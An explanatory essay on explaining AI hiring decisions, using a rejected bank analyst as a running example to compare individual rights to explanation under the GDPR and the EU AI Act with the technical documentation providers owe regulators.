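# Explaining AI to the people it affects and to regulators: what interpretability should serve

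## Two audiences for transparency about AI

Transparency about artificial intelligence covers two kinds of information with different readers. An individual explanation is for a person affected by a decision, and describes how an organisation used an AI system to help reach it. System documentation is for regulators, auditors and the organisations that use a system, and its makers write it to record the system's design, data, tests, limits and risk controls. European law now calls for both. Interpretability research, the study of how AI models produce their outputs, could contribute to either. But researchers have limited time and outsiders have little access to the leading models, so people in the field disagree about which readers the research should serve first.

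Suppose someone applies to a bank for a job as an analyst. The bank's recruiters use a screening product bought from a software company. That company built the product on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which a third company developed and sells access to. The product scores 400 CVs against the job description and ranks them. The recruiters open the top 30. The applicant, ranked 140th, gets a two-line rejection.

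Cases like this are fairly common. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of US human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the company gathers "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they also allege that applicants get no opportunity to correct mistakes.

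A survey of recent users of an Australian job platform suggests what the rejected analyst would want to know (Olckers, Vidler and Walsh, 2022, *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*). Of the 130 people who answered a question along these lines, 53% wanted to know why they had failed and 27% how they could improve. Thirteen asked for honesty in some form, five of them using the word "truth". Only 29% of the whole sample had received an explanation from the employer. Of the nearly 13,000 people invited, 141 completed the survey, so applicants with a grievance are probably overrepresented, but most people would expect applicants to ask these questions.

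The analyst has two more questions. The first is whether the software read the CV correctly or turned a year of parental leave into a year of unemployment. The second is what an applicant can contest, and before whom. Job seekers seem to care a good deal about being able to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 of them to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. A human re-review after rejection raised the chance that respondents would pick a system by about 16 percentage points, a "meaningful explanation" by 13 and an independent bias audit by 7. The explanation was only a label on a screen, so the result measures the appeal of the idea, not whether a real explanation would satisfy anyone.

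A regulator looking at the same product has different questions. Does it push qualified women, older people, or people with foreign degrees down the list more often than others? Did anyone test it before the bank bought it, and on whose CVs? Who is responsible if it fails? One rejection letter is almost useless for answering these questions, because this kind of discrimination shows up as a pattern across many applicants. The analyst's file also can't help the regulator find out whether the underlying model, which other customers use to write software or answer medical queries, could cause serious harm elsewhere, for instance by helping an attacker break into a power company's network.

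The two lists overlap. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people, including job seekers, employment counsellors and retirees, ask whatever they liked about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' employment chances or a health wristband. Participants asked which features the system considers and whether its data are correct. They also asked questions a regulator would ask: who is responsible for the system, why anyone wants to deploy it and what mistakes it is likely to make. The set-up encouraged these broader questions because each participant had to vote on whether the system should be adopted. Someone who has received a rejection may well ask narrower ones.

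### Who knows what along the chain

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. It has a term for each of the four parties in this example, who each have a different part of the answer. The company that developed the model and the company that built the screening product are both providers, because each develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The bank, which uses the system, is the deployer. The analyst is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system, whether or not that person ever uses it.

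The model developer has the deepest technical knowledge. It has the training data, the results of its own tests, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. It can also record the model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a CV. But it has no particular reason to know that a bank is hiring an analyst, or what the bank considers a good one.

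The product provider knows how the CV becomes a rank. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a product into stages: software extracts the facts from the CV, converts them into numerical form, scores the candidate against the job description and draws up a shortlist, after which a human decides. The product provider wrote the instructions to the model and can experiment from outside, for example by deleting a line from a CV and checking whether the score changes. If the model is closed, the provider cannot look inside it, because that requires white-box access, meaning permission to examine weights and activations as well as inputs and outputs. Documentation does not make up for this. Punzi and colleagues point out that what the AI Act entitles a product provider to receive from the model developer is a strict subset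 of what the authorities can obtain, and trade secrecy can reduce it further.

The bank gets even less information. Its job description and its recruiters' decision to stop reading at number 30 are part of why the analyst lost out, but it sees only the result of the scoring. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a review of research and regulation on AI hiring, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) report that employers often get high-level summaries instead of detailed system documentation and cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms, although they carry the legal liability.

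The recruiters may also give an unreliable account of their own decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States and use generative AI. They typically said they had the final say, but AI had helped define the job's qualifications, write the interview rubrics and summarise the candidates, so it had shaped the material they used to decide. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, but it suggests that a recruiter could sincerely describe the decision to the analyst and still leave out AI's influence on it.

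The rejected analyst knows their own CV better than anyone and would immediately see that the software had misread their parental leave if someone showed them the record it extracted, but they were given only the rejection letter.

So the bank has the duty to answer, because it made the decision and dealt with the applicant, but whoever built the components has the means to do so. A regulator can demand documents from every company in the chain, whereas the analyst can normally turn only to the bank.

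One remedy would be for each company to explain its own component and pass the explanation down the chain. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI Supply Chains*, with a hiring tool as their motivating case. In their model, every company computes a local linear explanation. It changes the inputs to its component slightly many times, records the outputs, and fits the straight-line rule that best describes the response near one applicant. The last company then uses the chain rule of calculus to combine these rules into an explanation of the whole system. Each rule contains some estimation error, and combining the rules multiplies the errors. For a simple chain of d components, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error at the bottom is at most C^(d−1) times the error at the top, plus another term that also accumulates along the chain. The constant C depends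 on how large and how noisy the separate explanations are. When C is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Hopkins and colleagues then ran simulations with toy neural networks and artificial data. As the chain grew longer, the assembled explanation pointed further away from one computed with access to the whole system, and a person who followed it would have had to change more about themselves to reverse the decision. A product provider could avoid the problem by probing the full pipeline, but this would take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, and Hopkins and colleagues assume companies will not do it unless they must. The finding gives the analyst a reason to distrust an explanation that has passed through several companies, but it does not show that an accurate one is out of reach.

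Regulators have better access but face a similar difficulty. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a CV parser that shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination once it is connected to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Good documentation of every part may therefore fail to describe the whole system, and they think no single company could audit that system even if all the others cooperated. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) concluded from interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people working on high-risk systems also do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

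### What counts as an explanation

Researchers don't agree on what an explanation is. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) collect several competing definitions in *Explainability in Context* and argue that what makes an explanation good depends on its audience.

A local explanation covers one output of a model, for example, "The gap in your employment lowered your score." A global explanation covers how the model behaves across many inputs, for example, "Gaps of more than a year lower scores for most applicants." An individual explanation must cover more than the model's output, because the analyst's rejection also depended on the recruiters' decision to read only 30 CVs. Before any decision, a bank can tell applicants that it uses AI, and a provider can test its product and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk AI system meets the legal requirements before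 it is sold or used. But no one can explain why this applicant ranked 140th until after the ranking.

Explanation also differs from justification. An explanation identifies what produced the outcome, while a justification gives reasons for thinking the outcome acceptable. The bank explains the rejection by saying that the software marked the analyst down for a career gap, and justifies it by saying that the job requires up-to-date knowledge of banking rules. It might have thought of that justification a week after the decision. Someone who wants to contest the rejection needs the explanation to find out what happened and the justification to know what reasons to dispute.

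The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020, causes the most trouble. An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to its reader and faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading the patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this text would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would accurately describe a bad classifier. The analyst has more reason to worry about an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings such an explanation can look like principled reasoning while it hides bias.

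Faithfulness comes in degrees, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that any check of it must be one the explanation could fail. Some methods fail badly, giving the same output after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, so their output does not describe what the model learned. An explanation that passes a check may still be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those that match its internal steps. A rule about years of experience might predict the bank's rankings very well even though the model was responding to graduation dates, and hence to age, which would matter to an employment tribunal.

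People use "interpretability" and "explainability" more loosely. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls a model interpretable if people can understand from its structure how it makes predictions, as with a small decision tree. It calls a model explainable if the model, or a simpler stand-in for it, can supply a readable description of what informed the decision. The survey then uses the two words interchangeably, as most people do. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act also uses them interchangeably and that companies cannot tell what they are liable for.

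A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change, such as two more years of experience in credit analysis. A feature attribution, of which SHAP is the best-known kind, divides a model's output among the input features as positive or negative contributions, such as a deduction for a career gap and an addition for a degree. Olckers and colleagues match counterfactuals to applicants' wish to know how to improve, and attributions to their wish to know which factors decided the outcome. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation but may not accurately reflect how the model reached that answer. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal activations and weights, so it requires white-box access. For regulators, developers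 publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model's uses, test results, limits and safety measures.

### Where the views part

People who would put the affected person first and people who would put regulators first disagree partly about how much one applicant's claim to an answer should weigh against everyone else's safety. That is a disagreement about values, but much of the dispute is about facts. One factual question is whether anyone can truthfully explain a single decision when a large language model produced the score. If the best available explanation is only plausible, a right to an explanation could leave the analyst worse off than getting none, because the reasons given could be reassuring but have nothing to do with the result. Another question is whether a true explanation would help. The analyst might use it to get the error about parental leave corrected and the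 application reconsidered, or might learn only that 139 people scored higher.

The case for transparency to regulators is also uncertain, because it depends on how much an inspector can learn about a frontier model from the developer's documents or from the weights. Documents can be incomplete, and methods for interpreting weights are new. It is also unclear whether the same research can serve both audiences. A technique that reliably showed which parts of a CV affected a model's score, and through what internal steps, would help both the analyst and the inspector. If no such technique is likely soon, research on explanations for applicants takes time away from finding out what the model could do in other settings.

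## What the law owes a person affected by a decision

The rejected analyst can seek an explanation under two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, entitles people to information about certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. Neither law specifies how much the bank must tell the analyst. For the GDPR, much of the answer comes from a dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract.

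### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

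The company told CK that it had calculated her score by giving certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent, including the score itself, showed that she had very good credit. Yet the refusal was based on profiling that rated her too unreliable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. CK had received an unfaithful explanation, in the sense used earlier, and she could tell only because it contradicted the refusal.

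On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had broken the GDPR, it held, because it had neither explained how the score came about nor given sufficient reasons why it could not. That ruling became final. CK then asked the City Council of Vienna, which is responsible for enforcing such rulings, to make the company comply. The council refused on the ground that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which now had to decide what exactly the company must hand over, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert considered this the minimum:

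- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which the company gave different data the same value.

To check whether the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's own. The Vienna court agreed that checking would be impossible without it, and reasoned that the right would then be worthless because any company could send out false information. But such a list could contain other people's data, and the company still claimed a trade secret, so in February 2022 the court referred a long series of questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, interpreting the law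 and leaving the Vienna court to finish the case. More than five years after her win, CK was still litigating over what it entitled her to.

### What the Court of Justice decided

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. They claim it from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process their data. The Court of Justice found that translations of "meaningful" differ. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to contest it and put their own point of view.

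The Court derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out an account that is merely plausible, so the Court has in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement.

The Court quoted earlier guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities instead of adopting the expert's list as the content of that explanation. The guidelines tell controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Sending them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person would understand neither.

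The Court also held that a controller must explain its processing, however complex it is. A bank that scores CVs with software built on a frontier model will find this hard, since even the model's developer may be unable to say why a particular CV scored badly. The judgment concerned a credit score with identifiable factors, and the Court did not discuss what a controller should do if nobody can give an explanation that is both true and intelligible.

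The Court said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation might tell CK, for example, that the company would have passed her if she had lived at another address. This gives controllers some relief, because a company can often find such an explanation by testing the system from outside. Tristan Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, a legal commentary on the judgment, sees counterfactuals as a suitable tool for controllers in other cases too, but warns that the passage belongs to a case in which a high score had accompanied a refusal. More caution seems right. The Court wrote that a national court "could" accept a counterfactual as clear enough, not that a single counterfactual always describes the procedure and principles applied.

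CK's results contradicted each other. The Court ruled that if the Vienna court finds that the actual profiling differed from what the company had sent her, the company must explain the difference and how it obtained the actual result.

The Court separated CK's right to an explanation from her right to see the personal data held about her and check that they are correct. The second right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1). Personal data include data that a controller generates about someone, and the Court held that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile that the operator had relied on. This right may be more useful to the job applicant than the right to an explanation, because it should cover the record that the software extracted from the CV and so reveal any mistake about parental leave. It would not show how the software used that record.

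The explanation itself is harder to test, particularly if the company says that the necessary information is secret or concerns other people. The company must then give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and national law cannot fix the result in advance. A company therefore can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret, but the person may have to rely on a judge or official who has seen evidence withheld from them.

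### When a decision counts as automated

All this depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR prohibits these decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to decisions of this kind, so it is uncertain how far the duty extends to decisions in which a human took part.

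A credit agency cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by saying that it only calculates a score and that a human at the bank decides. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued this against a woman whose loan application a bank had refused. In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected the argument and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency could have declined to explain because it had not made the decision, and the lender would have had no explanation to give because it had not produced the score. The Court had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling.

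The bank's recruiters chose from the top 30 applications, and nobody opened the analyst's, which was ranked 140th, so the ranking came close to being the whole decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of automated decision-making, and after SCHUFA the analyst has a good argument that the ranking qualifies. The recruiters would probably say that they, not the software, rejected the analyst, and the bank could answer that they were free to read further down the list. An applicant ranked 25th, whose CV a recruiter read and then rejected, has a much weaker claim under Article 22, even if the score influenced the recruiter.

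Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Radtke recounts a second argument against such a right. Articles 13 and 14, which set out what a company must tell people when it collects their data, use the same words about "the logic involved" as Article 15. A company can't explain a decision it hasn't made yet, so opponents concluded that the words must mean a general description of the system in all three articles. Radtke replies that an access request under Article 15 would then add nothing to the general notice, and that the Court had already called for more specific information under that article in an earlier case about the Austrian postal service. The 2025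 judgment, which relied in part on recital 71, settled the dispute for now.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act leaves out the word "solely". Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's official guide to the provision, the right covers a decision a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The applicant ranked 25th could therefore use it even though a human made the decision, as long as the software's output formed part of the basis. The article does not make clear how large a part the output must have played.

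The duty falls on the deployer, here the bank. The analyst has no claim under Article 86 against the company that built the screening product or the one that trained the model, and the article itself does not require either company to help the bank answer. The bank will have to work from the instructions and documents that the AI Act requires providers to supply, or from whatever it negotiated in its contract.

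Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, including credit. It excludes point 2 of the list, which concerns safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. It also excludes systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, so a patient whose treatment depended on AI in a medical device has no right under this article.

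Some systems used for a listed purpose are also not high-risk. Article 6 of the Act contains what officials call a filter, which lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasons, and authorities can overrule it. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to a system exempted by the filter. The company that sells the CV-ranking product should not be able to use the filter, because systems that profile people are excluded from it.

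The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, "in a way that they consider" adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person therefore doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation, which is sensible, since the explanation may be the only way to find out whether there was any.

The analyst can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". To explain the system's role, the bank could say that software scored and ranked 400 CVs and that its recruiters read only the first 30. This would be valuable, because the two-line rejection mentioned neither fact, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The article does not define "the main elements of the decision taken". The phrase could be read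 generously to include the features of the CV that lowered the score, or so narrowly that the bank could say it preferred candidates with more recent banking experience and leave out how the software measured that. The GDPR's standard, as the Court of Justice now reads it, is stricter on this point, because it covers the procedure that the controller actually applied. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the bank's reply.

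Two further paragraphs of Article 86 narrow the right. One allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with it. The other limits Article 86 to cases where EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. Article 86 therefore applies only where the GDPR does not already provide the right, and the more broadly the Court of Justice interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, the less Article 86 adds.

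Radtke thinks the two provisions cover almost the same decisions, since AI that makes decisions about people nearly always processes their personal data. On that view, Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role, which could, for instance, show how several systems interacted and so support a product liability claim. This seems to underrate the word "solely" in Article 22. Most employers and banks say a human makes the final decision. Where that is true, Article 22 may not apply, and Article 86 could be the applicant's only firm claim to an explanation. The GDPR is wider in a different respect, because it covers any automated processing, including a simple formula with equal weights that might not count as AI.

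### Whether Article 86 already applies

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reasons given in its recitals are that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

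Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". The postponement does not mention it, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies. On the face of the text, the analyst has had the right since then. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

The Commission addressed this point while the amendment was still a proposal, using Article 86 as its example in slides for a meeting of national delegations on 15 December 2025. The Council's secretariat circulated the slides as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission argued that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. It said that provisions outside the postponed sections may formally apply before then, but "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The proposal would have let the Commission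 bring the rules forward once standards were ready, while the adopted law uses fixed dates, but the Commission's reasoning doesn't depend on that difference.

This is only the Commission's opinion, and courts may disagree. An applicant could point out that lawmakers chose which sections to delay and did not delay the remedies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing from 2026, stresses that the deferral is limited to Chapter III and leaves other obligations relevant to high-risk systems in place, although its example is the transparency rules and not Article 86. The applicant could add that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list anyone can read today. The weakness of this argument is that Article 86 requires a system to be both listed and high-risk, and without Article 6 there is no way to know which listed systems are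 high-risk. The Commission's reading looks stronger, but the question is unsettled. If the Commission is right, Article 86 will not help the analyst before December 2027.

Even after the new date, Article 86 may not apply to older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, who include deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". On a literal reading, a bank that keeps using an older, unchanged screening product owes its applicants no explanation under Article 86, however long it uses the product.

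Recital 39 of the amending regulation makes the exemption wider than it first appears, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a company sells one copy of its product to a bank in November 2027, it can sell more copies to other banks in 2030 without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public bodies, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An applicant rejected by a public employer may therefore eventually get a right that an applicant rejected by a private bank never gets, even if both employers use identical software.

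Critics anticipated this. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole", and Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, pointed to AI used in hiring.

A court might hold that the exemption covers a product's design but not the duty to explain decisions. Recital 39 presents the exemption as a way of giving providers enough time, and the recital mostly concerns selling and certifying products. A bank needs no new certificate to tell a job applicant that software ranked the CVs. However, the wording of Article 111(2) makes this reading difficult, because it exempts operators from "this Regulation" as a whole. There is also some doubt about what counts as an unchanged design for products built on frontier models. Their makers often replace the underlying model with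 a newer one, which can alter the scores a great deal even if the interface looks the same. If that is a significant change, many such products will lose the exemption quickly.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of the software's age, so it remains the analyst's main resource for at least the next year. The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would amend it. One amendment would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the same decision. Another would give controllers more room to refuse access requests that they consider abusive because the person has a purpose other than protecting their data. A controller could raise that objection against a rejected applicant who asks for an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. After the AI amendments entered into force, White & Case reported that Parliament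 and Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes.

### The United States

American federal law has no general right of this kind. Its duties to explain depend on the type of decision, and the best-established one concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors that the system actually scored. The duty applies whether or not a human was involved, so a lender cannot avoid it by arguing that the decision was not "solely" automated.

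The reasons can lack detail, however. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. That tells the applicant more than "you did not score highly enough", but they would still have to guess whether the address was too recent, and by how much. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice had in mind for CK would provide that information.

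Someone who loses a job opportunity can't use this law, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act may help. It requires an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report to first give them a copy, so they can check it for mistakes. The applicants suing Eightfold AI rely on that Act, and their case depends largely on whether a court accepts that an AI-generated ranking is a consumer report.

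California and Colorado have gone further than the federal government. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making in areas including lending and hiring, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask what logic the system uses and how the business used its output to reach a decision about them. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a recruiter understands the score, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it, much as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

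Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that included a duty to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but postponed it the following year. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower statute on automated decision-making, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new statute, the organisation responsible for an adverse outcome must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. That is close to what Article 86 requires, and Colorado's version may take effect first.

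## What the law requires developers to document for regulators

The analyst can ask the bank to explain one rejection, but regulators can demand a file on the whole system, and European law prescribes much of what goes into it. In the analyst's case, the company that built the screening product has to document it as a high-risk AI system, and the company that trained the underlying model has to document the model.

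### The file on a high-risk system

Article 11 of the AI Act obliges a provider to write technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. The duty belongs to the part of the Act that the EU postponed to December 2027. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, and smaller companies may use a simplified form. For the CV-ranking product, the provider would have to write down:

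- what the product is for, which version this is, what hardware and software it works with, and what recruiters see on their screens;
- how the company built it, including any model it took from another company and how it adapted that model;
- the "general logic" of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and what the company assumed about the people it would assess;
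- where the training data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- how the company tested the product, on what data, and with what measures of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impact, together with signed and dated test reports;
- what human oversight the product needs, including technical measures that help the deployer interpret its output;
- how the company protects the product against attack;
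- how accurate the product is overall and for particular groups of people, what could go wrong, and why the chosen performance measures are suitable;
- the risk management system, in which the company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and decides what to do about them;
- later changes to the product, the technical standards the company applied, its declaration that the product complies, and its plan for monitoring the product after sale.

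A regulator who wanted to know whether the product pushes qualified women down the list would find the relevant tests in this file, if the company did them well. The file would be less useful for understanding how the product arrives at a score. A provider could describe the general logic by stating that software extracts the facts from a CV and a language model compares them with the job description. That description would be true but wouldn't explain why the model prefers one CV to another. Annex IV requires an assessment of the measures that help deployers interpret outputs, but it doesn't specify a method or a test of whether the interpretation is faithful.

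The provider must give some of this information to the bank. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's capacity "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". This requirement is the main link between the regulator's file and the explanation that the bank owes the analyst, but it is weak because a provider whose product offers no explanations could argue that the requirement does not apply. The provider would still have to show that deployers can interpret the scores.

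### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that companies and authorities can spot risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd, whose logs must show, for example, when someone used the system and who checked the match. For hiring software, the provider largely decides what to record. To reconstruct the analyst's score, an inspector would need at least the facts extracted from the CV, the instructions given to the model, the model version and its output.

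Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, but CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted more than five years. If an applicant complains late, the company may have already deleted the record of the decision, even though it must keep its general documentation for ten years.

### Who checks the file

Before selling the product, the provider puts it through a conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act's definition, which leaves open to whom the provider must demonstrate compliance. For hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its quality management, examines its documentation and confirms that its development process matches that documentation.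 It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

Under this procedure, no outsider has to read the file. The provider keeps it and gives it to a regulator only on request. A national authority can get full access to the documentation and, where relevant, to the training and test data. It can also obtain source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A product can be on sale for years before an authority has a reason to ask for the file, such as a complaint or an accident.

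Independent organisations called notified bodies check some other high-risk systems. A provider of biometric software needs this check unless it has fully applied the relevant technical standards. AI in a regulated product follows the rules for that product, which involve a notified body for many medical devices. The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers job applicants, who are assessed with software that only its provider has checked. It does not cover a patient whose treatment depends on AI in a medical device, although an outside expert has usually examined the device.

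Recital 125 of the Act explains this arrangement. Existing certifiers have experience with product safety, and the other high-risk uses pose different kinds of risk, so the Act limits outside checks "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend them later. Self-assessment also makes use of the provider's knowledge, since the provider knows the product best, and companies face fines if they break the rules or mislead an authority. But a company can check its own product honestly and still miss discrimination, given the lack of expertise that the FRA found in its interviews.

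The public can see a small part of the file. Providers must register most listed systems in an EU database, with a short description of the data each system uses and its "operating logic". For most uses, including hiring, the entry also includes the instructions for use. Once the duty takes effect, the analyst could look up what the provider told the bank about the product's accuracy and limits, but only by knowing which product the bank had used.

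### The file on a general-purpose model

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must cover the items listed in Annex XI, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. The provider must also give the companies that build products on the model, called downstream providers, a shorter set of information listed in Annex XII. It must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing the two sets of documentation, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

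Most large developers rely on a voluntary code to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted this code, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, but it gives developers a fairly predictable way to satisfy the Commission.

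The Code's transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, in which crosses show who may receive the answer to each field. The table lists some of the fields.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
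| Steps and methods of training, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against identifiable biases in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
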